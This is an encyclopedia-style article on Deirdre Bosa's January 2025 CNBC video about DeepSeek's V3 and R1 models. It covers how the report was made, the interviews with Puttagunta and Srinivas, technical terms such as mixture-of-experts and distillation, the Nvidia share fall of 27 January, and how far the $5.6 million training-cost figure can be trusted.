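# CNBC's January 2025 video report on DeepSeek and US dominance in AI

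## How CNBC came to report on DeepSeek

*How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* is a 40-minute video by Deirdre Bosa, then a technology anchor at the American business news channel CNBC, which released it on 24 January 2025. It covers DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company little known outside the field until that month. DeepSeek's new language models matched leading American ones on many tests and, by the company's own account, cost far less to train. Bosa asks what this meant for the American lead in AI and for the enormous sums American companies were spending to keep it.

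The video's first 15 minutes are an edited news report with a short introduction and three chapters titled "DeepSeek's triumph", "America undermined" and "Necessity is the mother of invention". The other 25 minutes are an interview with Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search engine. Jasmine Wu, Laura Batchelor and Drew Troast produced the video, Matt Soto edited it and Jeniece Pettitt was senior director.

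Bosa anchored TechCheck from CNBC's San Francisco bureau. It was a daily programme from April 2021 to February 2023, according to Roush (2026), in *Bosa departing CNBC to start AI show*. CNBC then kept the name for what *Deirdre Bosa*, a speaker page for the HumanX conference, calls a "franchise". This consisted of short segments inside other programmes, a podcast and occasional longer pieces such as this one. Before joining CNBC in 2012, Bosa had been an anchor and reporter in Beijing for the international news channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, and at CNBC she had covered Alibaba and Huawei. She left at the end of August 2026 for a daily live show about AI, which Axios' *Deirdre Bosa partners with Yahoo Finance on new AI live show* (2026) describes as a partnership between her and Yahoo Finance. It premiered on 9 November, according to Roush (2026), in *Bosa's new show on AI premieres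 today*.

### What the technical terms mean

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During a long stage called pre-training, chips process a huge body of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer to the real text. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, using example answers and rewards for good outputs, until it works as an assistant.

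Engineers measure this computing in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI training. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, compared DeepSeek's V3, the general model that set off CNBC's interest, with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model the American company Meta had released. Training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 and 30.8 million for Llama, on nearly the same amount of text. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, commented that models this capable were "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". Srinivas put DeepSeek's cluster at 2,048 chips, according to GoTranscript's *China's AI Leap* (2025), a machine transcript of the whole video. That many chips would take 57 days to run 2.8 million GPU-hours, which fits the "two months" in Bosa's script.

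V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek put the trained parameters online, and anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model privately and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Bosa and her guests call V3 "open source", a common but looser term, since DeepSeek did not release the training text. DeepSeek's paper describes the 14.8 trillion training tokens as "high-quality and diverse", and Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, found no further documentation of them.

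V3's efficiency comes partly from its mixture-of-experts design. Such a network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for any one token. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, counted 256 experts, with eight in use per token. V3's router makes a new choice for every token. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) instead describes the router as sending a whole request to the one network best suited to it, which makes each expert sound like a specialist in one subject. The design saves computation but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters.

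Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer needs only enough of the stronger model's answers, not its weights, and can buy those answers through the same API as any other customer. Companies often distill their own models, but they can also distill a competitor's, usually against its terms of service. Bosa suspected from the start that DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT.

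Developers train a reasoning model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from autumn 2024, was the best-known example when CNBC made the video. These steps require extra computing each time someone asks a question, whereas earlier progress had come mostly from longer and larger training runs. The method had helped most visibly in programming, where a program can test a solution and have the model try again.

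Nvidia makes both chips in the story. The H100 was its leading chip for AI training between 2022 and 2024, and US export controls kept it out of China. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower links between chips. Those links matter a great deal in training because a model of V3's size is too big for one chip, so thousands of chips share the work and have to keep exchanging results. On air, Bosa called the H800s "dumbed down".

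### DeepSeek before the video

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 he was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project. He had reportedly collected 10,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, before the US government restricted sales. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Three months later it made the laboratory a separate company, DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, which it continued to own and fund.

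Bosa tells her viewers that "very, very little is known" about the company, and that DeepSeek never replied to her several attempts to reach it. That was fair about its people, money and data, but more was known about its technology. DeepSeek had been releasing models, with papers, since November 2023. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, already used a mixture of experts, and in November 2024 it had opened a preview of R1, its reasoning model, to the public.

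DeepSeek put V3's weights online on 25 December 2024 with no announcement or description. Willison wrote that the release looked "very significant". Another programmer, Paul Gauthier, got early access and ran V3 through a coding test, where it scored 48.4%, second to o1. The paper and formal announcement followed on 26 December, when DeepSeek (2024) called V3 its "biggest leap forward yet" and gave its speed as 60 tokens a second, three times that of V2.

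Another passage in the V3 paper is relevant to dating CNBC's material. DeepSeek's researchers write that during post-training they distilled reasoning ability into V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". R1 therefore existed under that name in December, and a careful reader of the paper could have known this.

DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. In GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, grants that the innovation is real but calls the timing "political in nature". He may be right, but DeepSeek had shown the preview two months earlier, and a company that releases its most important model to date on Christmas Day, without explanation, does not seem to plan its releases around the American news.

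### From a short segment to a 40-minute video

Bosa's first segment on V3 aired on 30 December 2024, five days after the weights appeared. The transcript, GoTranscript's *DeepSeek Challenges AI Giants with Cost-Effective Model* (2025), has no broadcast date, but LanguaTalk's *TechCheck*, a dated list of the podcast's episodes, includes one on Chinese AI from that day. The episode's description, CNBC's *New Chinese AI Model Threatens American AI Dominance* (2024), matches the segment point for point.

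The earlier segment already contains most of the later report. Bosa tells her colleague in the studio that a Chinese laboratory has built a competitive model on H800s in two months for under $6 million. When she tried the model that morning and asked which model it was, the reply named OpenAI and GPT-4. From this she concludes that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and that OpenAI's "moat", the investors' word for whatever keeps competitors out, might be shrinking. She adds that one unnamed source had questioned some of the benchmarks but had still called V3 a massive development. She ends by asking whether training frontier models is still a good use of money for investors.

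The producers also reused footage. The line in the video's opening montage about a new model that "has all of the valley buzzing" comes from an introduction by Bosa's colleague on 30 December. In December Bosa said that Google and OpenAI had needed "billions and billions of dollars" to build their latest models, but the figure in the January video was hundreds of millions. The smaller figure is more consistent with the estimate of another guest in the report, the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, who says GPT-4 cost $80 million to $100 million to train.

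For three weeks after that first segment, no title in the TechCheck podcast list refers to a Chinese AI model. Bosa was gathering interviews, and on 7 January she recorded one with Chetan Puttagunta, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, whose comments recur through the report. She gives the date in GoTranscript's *AI Race*, a transcript of the full conversation. Puttagunta also says there that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave his keynote at the CES trade show "yesterday", which supports the date because Huang spoke on the evening of 6 January.

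The interview with Srinivas is undated but must be from about the same time, because Bosa refers to Huang's keynote "the other night". When she asks whether DeepSeek will turn to reasoning next, Srinivas answers "A hundred percent" and says he looks forward to what the company produces. He would not have put it that way after 20 January. His answer is a little surprising even for early January, since he says he had gone through the V3 paper. Bosa introduces the interview as a full conversation of more than 30 minutes, but the chapter lasts 25. Either she overstated the length or the editor made cuts.

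Neither man had inside knowledge of DeepSeek. Puttagunta told Bosa that the available information about the company's origins was second-hand, much of it from internet forums. Both were well placed to judge the published paper and the model, but they stood to gain if good models became cheap. Benchmark backs young companies that can't spend a billion dollars on training. Perplexity had decided not to train its own models, was already starting to use V3, and would, in Srinivas's words, "benefit a lot from model commoditization". Bosa tells viewers that he is "model agnostic", meaning that his product doesn't depend on any one company's model. This is true but leaves out his commercial interest. She raised her suspicion about ChatGPT's outputs with both men, and neither accepted it as a full explanation of V3.

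DeepSeek then released R1 in the same week as the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and chief executives and politicians began discussing the company. TechCheck ran an item on Chinese competition on 21 January and another on warnings from technology executives on 23 January. In a broadcast the following week, a speaker recalled that "the buzz started growing" at Davos, according to GoTranscript's record.

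Bosa showed a preview of the report on 24 January. This date is also inferred, from GoTranscript's *US Takes on China's AI Leap with New Exec Order* (2025), in which the presenter introduces the preview by mentioning Trump's executive order on AI, "out yesterday". Trump signed that order on 23 January. The presenter calls the piece a "month long deep dive". Bosa thanks Wu, Batchelor and Troast, who had begun researching the subject with her after what she calls "the DeepSeek Christmas Day drop", and discusses the story alongside a large spending figure that Meta had announced that morning. The full video went online the same day.

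So the two main interviews were about V3, but by the time the video came out, the news was about R1. Bosa's narration names R1 once, when she says that it beat o1 on some tests. Later she describes o1 as "still cutting edge" and wonders for how long. Srinivas says that nobody else has yet produced a system quite like o1, but DeepSeek had released R1, its answer to o1, four days before the video came out. The figures for cost and chips are also for V3. When Puttagunta says that AI research teams have become far more ambitious "in the last two weeks", he means the two weeks up to 7 January, though anyone watching on the 24th would naturally have thought of R1.

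CNBC re-released the video as a podcast on Monday 27 January under a new title, *Why China's DeepSeek is putting America's AI lead in jeopardy* (2025). By the time Bosa released the full Puttagunta conversation, DeepSeek was at the top of the app charts and technology shares were falling. She warned viewers that she had recorded the conversation before R1. Her introduction to the Srinivas interview does not include this warning.

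## What the report and its interviews say

Bosa makes her case in three steps, one per chapter. First, a cheap Chinese model has matched the best American ones despite the chip restrictions. Second, if that is possible, OpenAI's position and the industry's spending look shaky. Third, because the restrictions pushed DeepSeek to be efficient, the US government may have helped create a free product that developers everywhere will now adopt.

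Apart from Puttagunta and Srinivas, most of the speakers appear in clips from speeches and earlier broadcasts. Both transcripts of the video are automatic and don't name the speakers. GoTranscript's numbers the voices, while Coconote's *China's AI Advancements and Future Implications* doesn't separate them but is more accurate on names and wording. Most of the clips match known recordings, but in several of those the speaker was discussing something slightly different from what the report uses the clip for.

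### A cheap model that beat the American ones

Bosa starts by comparing the $5.6 million DeepSeek reportedly spent on V3 with OpenAI's spending of $5 billion a year, Google's 2024 capital spending, which was on course to exceed $50 billion, and Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI. The DeepSeek figure covers a single training run, while the others cover a whole company, data centres and a stake in a business. Bosa also says that V3 beat Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of 500 maths problems, a second maths test, coding competitions and a test of finding and fixing bugs.

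Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then calls DeepSeek's new model "super impressive". The producers placed this clip between the report's accounts of V3's cost and test scores. But Nadella, speaking at Davos on 22 January (Fortune, 2025), was praising a model that does "inference-time compute", which describes R1, not V3.

The next interviewee is Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. Scale had just released Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of the hardest questions professors could think up, and Wang says DeepSeek's model came top or roughly level with the best American ones. GoTranscript's transcript of his full CNBC interview, from the day before the video came out, shows that he too meant R1. He added that no model had scored above 10%.

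The producers left out a more important part of that interview, in which Wang said that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Straight after his clip, Bosa tells viewers that DeepSeek had used H800s, which showed that the controls "were not the chokehold D.C. intended". Wang offered no evidence for his claim, and he was hardly neutral, as his customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Scale had taken out a full-page newspaper ad that week saying America must win the AI war. Still, the report relies on him for DeepSeek's performance and omits his claim about its chips, which contradicts the script. Fortune (2025) published the claim on 27 January and reported that several experts doubted DeepSeek's account.

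Bosa had already raised this doubt on 7 January, when she asked Puttagunta whether anyone could be confident that DeepSeek hadn't trained V3 on banned H100s, and suggested that the company might have stockpiled chips before the ban. "I don't know enough to know what they were trained on," he answered, according to GoTranscript's record of the full conversation. He then said that DeepSeek had used "whatever hardware they were trained on" far more efficiently. The report includes only this second part and places it directly after Bosa's statement about the H800s, where it sounds like confirmation.

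To show that DeepSeek isn't alone, Bosa cites Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China who now runs the start-up 01.AI. Lee says his company trained its model for only $3 million. The model was Yi-Lightning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*. Lee was speaking in late 2024, before V3 came out. Bosa adds that Alibaba had cut the cost of its Qwen models by as much as 85% to attract developers.

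### Whether OpenAI could still defend its lead

The second chapter opens with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in early 2024 had put China two to three years behind. In a clip from the ABC programme *This Week*, he says that China "has caught up in the last six months" and names DeepSeek. Bosa presents his change of mind as a result of "China's breakthrough", but Schmidt was on ABC on 15 December, ten days before V3 appeared. The clip therefore isn't evidence about V3, though it is good evidence that some informed people already thought the gap was closing.

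Bosa then argues that training a model from scratch takes a great deal of capital, but that a developer who starts from a powerful open model can skip that stage and get near the frontier with a small team. Puttagunta says that reaching the frontier used to take hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a billion, and that DeepSeek had shown what was possible with $10 million to $30 million. The clip ends there, but in the full interview he adds that this "fits very well into the classic Silicon Valley venture capital model", in which investors put a small amount of money behind a talented team, as his own firm, Benchmark, does.

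To explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly, Bosa plays a clip of Puttagunta defining distillation. She then cites V3 output that identified the model as GPT-4 and a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it is "relatively easy to copy something that you know works". She concludes that DeepSeek did more than copy, but states as fact that it "emulated GPT by leveraging OpenAI's existing outputs and architecture principles".

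Puttagunta had been much more careful. When Bosa asked him how DeepSeek kept its costs so low, he began with small American teams, which use distillation to make a small model very good at one specialised task. He drew a rough contrast with DeepSeek, which he said "did it in a very generalized way", and he credited a mixture-of-experts design that it had pushed further than anyone else. Bosa then asked directly whether DeepSeek had essentially trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, and he said, "It's unclear that that's what they did," though his earlier wording could be taken to mean distillation on a large scale. He assumed that DeepSeek had made some use of other models, which he considered normal. He also thought it had very good data of its own, and he pointed out that V3 behaved differently from ChatGPT on benchmarks.

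Puttagunta was also more restrained about how good V3 was. The video opens with the claim that China's latest breakthrough "has leapfrogged the world", but he called V3 a GPT-4-class model, "maybe a half generation behind" the frontier in Silicon Valley. He said a competitor can reach the frontier in a quarter or two, but by then the leading laboratories have pushed it further out and so keep their advantage. In the report, Bosa mentions only the risk to the leaders, saying that a company with the lead today "could lose it tomorrow".

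The missing half matters to her question about spending. If the leaders keep improving their models, their billions buy a lead of some months, and the value of that investment depends on what customers will pay to have the best model early. In his CNBC interview, Wang predicted that simpler uses would go to open or more basic models, but that customers would still pay for the most advanced capabilities. No one in the report makes this argument.

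Bosa sees OpenAI as the most exposed company. It had raised over $6 billion in its last funding round but had yet to make a profit, and it was losing staff. Unlike Google and Amazon, it had no cloud or advertising business to pay for its models. She thinks reasoning is its best remaining defence, but then brings on a speaker, unnamed in both transcripts, who says researchers at Berkeley had just built a reasoning model for $450.

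That model was Sky-T1, and its training took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. But the researchers had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training. The $450 figure is therefore evidence that adding some reasoning ability to a good model can be very cheap, not that a newcomer could build the whole model for that amount. Bosa closes the discussion of OpenAI with a line from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who calls AI model building "a money trap".

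### Scarcity, and a free Chinese model

The third chapter begins with the purpose of the chip restrictions, which Bosa describes as keeping American technology on American ground. It then shows President Trump saying "we want to keep it in this country". In the speech, which is archived by the American Presidency Project, Trump was announcing Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and other companies to build data centres in the United States. He was talking about where to invest, not about which chips China may buy.

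Srinivas makes the main argument. He says that "necessity is the mother of invention" and that DeepSeek's engineers built something more efficient because they had to work around their limits. In the clip that follows, Puttagunta marvels at how much progress DeepSeek made with so little capital, but in its original context his remark is about algorithms and he doesn't mention the restrictions. Lee would have supported the argument better. In the talk his clips came from, he said that American rules limited his company's access to chips and that with only 2,000 of them "the team has to figure out how to use it". His engineers built layers of cached results and a specialised system for running the model, which turned a computing problem into a memory problem.

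The idea that scarcity encouraged efficiency has some support, but it comes from people with a product to sell or a use for cheap models. That doesn't show the restrictions helped China overall. DeepSeek might have built a better model with more chips, and Srinivas himself says in the interview that bigger models tend to be smarter, which "naturally" puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Wang thought the controls would limit these companies from then on, however many chips they already had.

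Bosa next argues that developers will choose DeepSeek because it is open and cheap. To support the point about price, the report uses another clip of Lee, who says that "our inference cost is 10 cents per million tokens", a thirtieth of the typical charge for a comparable model, and compares this with $4.40 from OpenAI. Lee means 01.AI's price, but a viewer could easily take it for DeepSeek's because the clip appears in the middle of a passage on DeepSeek.

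If the cheapest good model is Chinese and free, American companies may build their products on it. Srinivas warns that its makers would then "own the mindshare, the ecosystem", and that they could change the licence later. Bosa adds that China's government requires models to embody "core socialist values", and that studies had found that models from Tencent and Alibaba censored the Tiananmen Square massacre and denied human rights abuses. If many developers adopt such models, she says, the effects could reach ordinary users who don't know which model they are using. The worry is reasonable, but the report includes no test of censorship in DeepSeek's own model, which Bosa had been using since December.

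An unnamed speaker describes a contest between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI" and says that only two countries can build the technology at scale. The speaker is probably Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in which case the warning about Chinese models comes from an executive of the company with the most to lose from them. Lehane uses nearly the same words about the two countries in Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*. He also made the same contrast while explaining why America needed Stargate, in a radio interview that Michigan Public (2025) carried six days after the video.

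### The interview with Srinivas

Srinivas admires V3 more for its engineering than for its price. He explains that Meta's best open model was close to GPT-4 in quality, but at 405 billion parameters it was far too big for an ordinary computer, and the 70-billion version was weaker. Neither Mistral in France nor any American company had an open model that was cheap, fast and as good as the best closed ones. DeepSeek then released V3, which was roughly as good as GPT-4o and, by his estimate, ten times cheaper to use than GPT-4 and fifteen times cheaper than Claude Sonnet. He says there was a gap for a "small" model, although V3 has more parameters in total than Meta's largest.

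He estimates that DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s did the work of 1,000 to 1,500 H100s, a twentieth to a thirtieth of the usual number for a model in GPT-4's class. He also says that DeepSeek's computing power was about what American PhD students can get, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure because very few students have 2,000 such chips to themselves for two months.

Srinivas was most impressed by the stability of the training described in the V3 paper. Engineers track a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the real text and should fall steadily. In mixture-of-experts models it often jumps, and the team has to restart from a saved copy. This is partly because it is hard to keep the experts evenly used. If the router keeps picking the same few, the others learn little. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective,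 which can make the model slightly worse at its real task. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, raising an expert's priority when it was used too little and lowering it when it was used too much. Srinivas calls this balancing "without adding additional hacks". Because the process is stable, DeepSeek could also run it again later with more or better data.

Srinivas also praises DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic. As far as he knew, most American companies still trained with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits instead saves memory and reduces the data that chips have to send one another, which is an advantage on H800s because their links are slower. But 8-bit numbers are less exact, and the rounding errors can spoil a training run. DeepSeek used 8 bits for part of the calculation and worked out which steps needed more precision. Srinivas says he wouldn't be surprised if Meta used some of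 these ideas in its next Llama model.

Bosa suggests to Srinivas that if V3 was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, it "just was copied". Srinivas answers that the internet is now full of text from ChatGPT, including posts where people left in the part where the chatbot says it is a language model. Any company that collects trillions of tokens from the web will pick some of this up, and he recalls that Elon Musk's company xAI had described the same problem. V3 could therefore call itself ChatGPT whether or not DeepSeek had deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Srinivas doesn't offer a way to tell which happened. He thinks it matters little because everybody in the field copies, and OpenAI itself built on Google's transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

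When Bosa brings up warnings by Musk and Altman about letting China win, he tells her to separate what Altman says from Altman's self-interest. He says the attempts to hold China back "didn't even matter" because China caught up anyway. He thinks it would be more dangerous for China to have the best open model and "all the American developers are building on that". The producers put this line in the video's opening montage without the words about danger, so it sounds like a description of what was already happening. Even Perplexity, one of the more eager adopters, was only beginning to use V3.

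Bosa asks whether it matters that the model is Chinese if the weights are open. Srinivas says people should trust open source whoever makes it, because they can run the model on their own machines and "are in charge of the model". Running the model locally keeps a user's data away from DeepSeek, but any political bias from training remains in the weights. Srinivas also worries about licences. DeepSeek could close its next model but could hardly take back copies already downloaded, so the danger would be to companies that were counting on the next model.

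His advice is to stop putting all the energy into "banning them, stopping them" and to build something better. He places his hopes in Meta, and says that American companies, including his own, no longer have an excuse not to attempt a model like V3. He still sees value in expensive chips, because a company in a hurry would want the best ones and the best researchers prefer to work where something happens first.

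Srinivas also made several forecasts for 2025. He was certain that an open model at least as good as GPT-4o, and much cheaper, would arrive, most likely from a company other than OpenAI. This forecast carried little risk, since he had just described V3 in almost those terms. He expected Meta to release an open model better than V3. He also expected several companies to have reasoning models by the end of the year, and these models to start becoming commodities as ordinary language models had. He was sure that open models would match the abilities of existing models at a fifth to a tenth of the price, but he gave no date. He wouldn't predict whether reasoning would take little enough computing power to run on a phone.

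The last part of the conversation covers Perplexity's own business, including its first experiments with advertising. Most of Perplexity's users paid nothing and expected quick answers, so every fall in the price of a model cut the cost of serving them. Bosa tells him that he looks "very, very smart" for staying out of the race to build models, and doesn't ask how his interest in cheap models might affect his view of DeepSeek.

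### Which risks the video covers

The risks in the report are the loss of America's lead, Chinese censorship and dependence on a Chinese supplier, which all concern who controls AI. The report hardly mentions whether the systems themselves might be dangerous, through misuse or because their makers can't fully control them. Bosa mentions AI safety once, when she contrasts DeepSeek's one-line mission statement with the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have sections on "AI safety and responsibility". She doesn't ask whether DeepSeek tested V3 for dangerous uses, or what it means that anyone can download a model this capable and remove its safeguards.

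Bosa's source material included discussion of AI's risks. In the ABC interview that supplied Schmidt's clip, he also said that people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it can improve itself. In an exchange left out of the report, Bosa told Puttagunta that the risks Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever talk about seemed to get less attention than before. Puttagunta answered as an investor in business software, saying that AI systems are unpredictable and can cause errors throughout a company, so customers need to know who stands behind them. He said American firms could perhaps sell DeepSeek's models with added security and guarantees. Bosa said that there were bigger, "humanity level questions". Puttagunta agreed, but returned to the need to know which companies were behind the models.

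## Reception, the market fall and the dispute over cost

CNBC posted the video at noon New York time on Friday 24 January 2025. Bosa's page for it gives no view count, and there is no reliable dated figure elsewhere. The best sign of a large audience is that within days CNBC re-released the video as a podcast and published the whole Puttagunta interview. Bosa introduced the interview by telling viewers that "we've heard you loud and clear", according to GoTranscript's transcript. Shares were already falling by then, which may have brought in some of those viewers.

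*Small Wars Journal*, a website on military affairs, reposted the video late on 25 January. It called for caution because China "has been known to exaggerate advancements for strategic advantages", and used "supposedly" when describing how much DeepSeek had done with limited resources. The post presents the video as a study of R1 and its training methods, although the report is mostly about V3. Other people soon confused the two models in the same way when discussing the cost.

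CNBC's description of the video said that DeepSeek had "ignited panic throughout Silicon Valley". One forum user called this "clickbaity" and asked, "Who exactly is panicking?" After watching, the same user was impressed by the low cost but suspected, without giving evidence, that the Chinese government had secretly paid for part of the training. The complaint was fair on 24 January, since Puttagunta and Srinivas, the two people Bosa interviewed at length, both welcomed V3. By Monday the word "panic" was easier to defend. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) mentions reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had set up "war rooms" of engineers to study what DeepSeek had done.

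### The fall of 27 January

By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, which took $589 billion off the company's value, according to Fortune (2025). NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that this was the largest one-day loss for any US company.

Shares in other companies fell too. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19% during the day and Oracle, a partner in the Stargate data-centre plan, about 15%. The power company Constellation lost 20% and its rival Vistra more than a quarter. Both power companies had risen in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need a great deal of electricity. Their fall suggests that investors now feared AI would need less computing than they had thought, which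 was close to Bosa's argument about spending.

Some analysts disagreed immediately. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told clients that the fall was a chance to buy, because training a competitive model for consumers was much easier than building American companies' infrastructure. Nvidia was still worth more than $3 trillion on Thursday (Axios, *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock*, 2025). A year later, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*.

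### Whether the video helped cause the fall

The timing alone does not show that the video caused the market fall. CNBC compared a cost of $5.6 million with costs in the billions on a Friday, and the next trading day brought a record loss. But US exchanges close at weekends, so prices on Monday morning reflected the many things investors had learned since Friday afternoon.

R1 itself is the most obvious possible cause of Monday's fall, but it had been public for a week, and investors had traded for four days without a comparable drop. They may have needed time to try the model and read the paper. The app's rise came closer to the fall, and people with no interest in benchmarks could see it on their phones.

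Wang's CNBC interview of 23 January could have influenced investors in either direction. He praised R1, but he also said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If DeepSeek had needed that many, its success was hardly bad news for Nvidia.

Another possible cause of the market fall is a 12,000-word essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger and former investment analyst, who argued that investors should bet against Nvidia's shares. He wrote it between Friday afternoon and early Saturday, according to a MarketWatch article reposted as *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. DeepSeek was only part of his case. As Willison (2025) explains in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, Emanuel went through Nvidia's advantages one at a time, including its programming software, its fast links between chips and its ability to keep reinvesting profits. The essay had 35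 readers at first. Then Chamath Palihapitiya, the investor whose "money trap" line Bosa had used in the report, shared it with 1.8 million followers, and another well-known investor, Naval Ravikant, shared it with 2.6 million, according to Slashdot's summary of MarketWatch's story, *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. Many people could therefore have seen the essay, but these figures don't show that they sold shares because of it.

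Bosa's segment of 30 December had already given CNBC's viewers the cost argument, and no comparable fall followed. So that argument was not enough by itself to move the market. The main changes between that segment and her January report were R1 and the popularity of the app. Timing can't separate the effects of possible causes that arrived over the same weekend. In his account of the fall, McKenna names R1's results, the low cost figure and the app, but not the video. Bosa's report probably helped to spread the cost comparison among people who follow markets, but there is no direct evidence that it affected prices.

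### What the $5.6 million covers

The $5.576 million figure comes from a table in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report. The report lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. It assumes that an H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour.

The $2 rental rate is hypothetical. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein called it "fine, but not really what they did", in a note that MacroBusiness' *Deepseek. Don't panic!* (2025) reproduces. The reported hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from V3's size, using general formulas for the computing a model needs. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported honestly, but a much larger hidden training run isn't needed to explain the model.

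DeepSeek never presented the sum as the whole cost of V3. Directly below the total in the paper, DeepSeek wrote that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train models that differ in one feature to see whether that feature helps. To test their method for balancing the experts, DeepSeek's researchers trained two models of 229 billion parameters and two of 16 billion. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens, so these four models took about 6% as much computing as V3's main run, or some $300,000 at the same rate. This was one experiment among many. The total also excludes salaries and chip purchases.

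Even the post-training figure of 5,000 GPU hours seems to exclude the training of an early R1 model, whose outputs V3 used to learn some of its reasoning. That training could hardly have fit within 5,000 hours, since the first stage of R1's own training later took DeepSeek 101,000.

In Bosa's comparison, OpenAI's yearly spending is about 900 times the DeepSeek figure, and Google's capital spending is about 9,000 times that figure. OpenAI's costs included salaries, research, failed experiments and the computing needed to answer users' questions. Google was buying buildings and equipment that would last for years and also serve its search engine and cloud customers.

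A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published its GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, its training would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3's. Most of that gap is because Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text. OpenAI hasn't published GPU-hours for GPT-4. Kai-Fu Lee's estimate of $80 million to $100 million would make GPT-4 14 to 18 times as expensive to train as V3. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News.

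The other fair comparison is between whole companies, which requires an estimate of total spending. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident, in *DeepSeek Debates* for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek has not confirmed these outside estimates, and they cover machines it shared with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. The $1.6 billion, spent over several years, is a small fraction of what Google spent in 2024 alone. But it is far more than a small start-up could raise, which weakens Puttagunta's suggestion that $10 million to $30 million might now be enough to reach the frontier.

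Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quotes, thought a $6 million run could produce a model of R1's quality if the laboratory had "already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research" and had access to much larger clusters. By then many people were attributing V3's cost to R1. McKenna also did this, writing that DeepSeek made R1 for under $6 million.

### Whether the efficiency was real

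Most of the critics didn't think DeepSeek had faked its results. Bernstein's analysts denied that DeepSeek had built "OpenAI for USD 5M" but said its models "look fantastic", according to The Tribune's *DeepSeek looks fantastic but not a miracle*. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong but credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

They also argued that falling costs were normal. By the estimates they cite, the computing needed for a given level of ability drops to a quarter every year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the improvement could be as much as tenfold. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Five months of progress would cut the computing by a little less than half at the slower rate and by about 60% at Amodei's, both far short of a factor of 11. But Llama may be too inefficient to be a fair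 comparison. Meta had chosen a design without separate experts, and laboratories that keep their methods secret could already have been more efficient than Meta.

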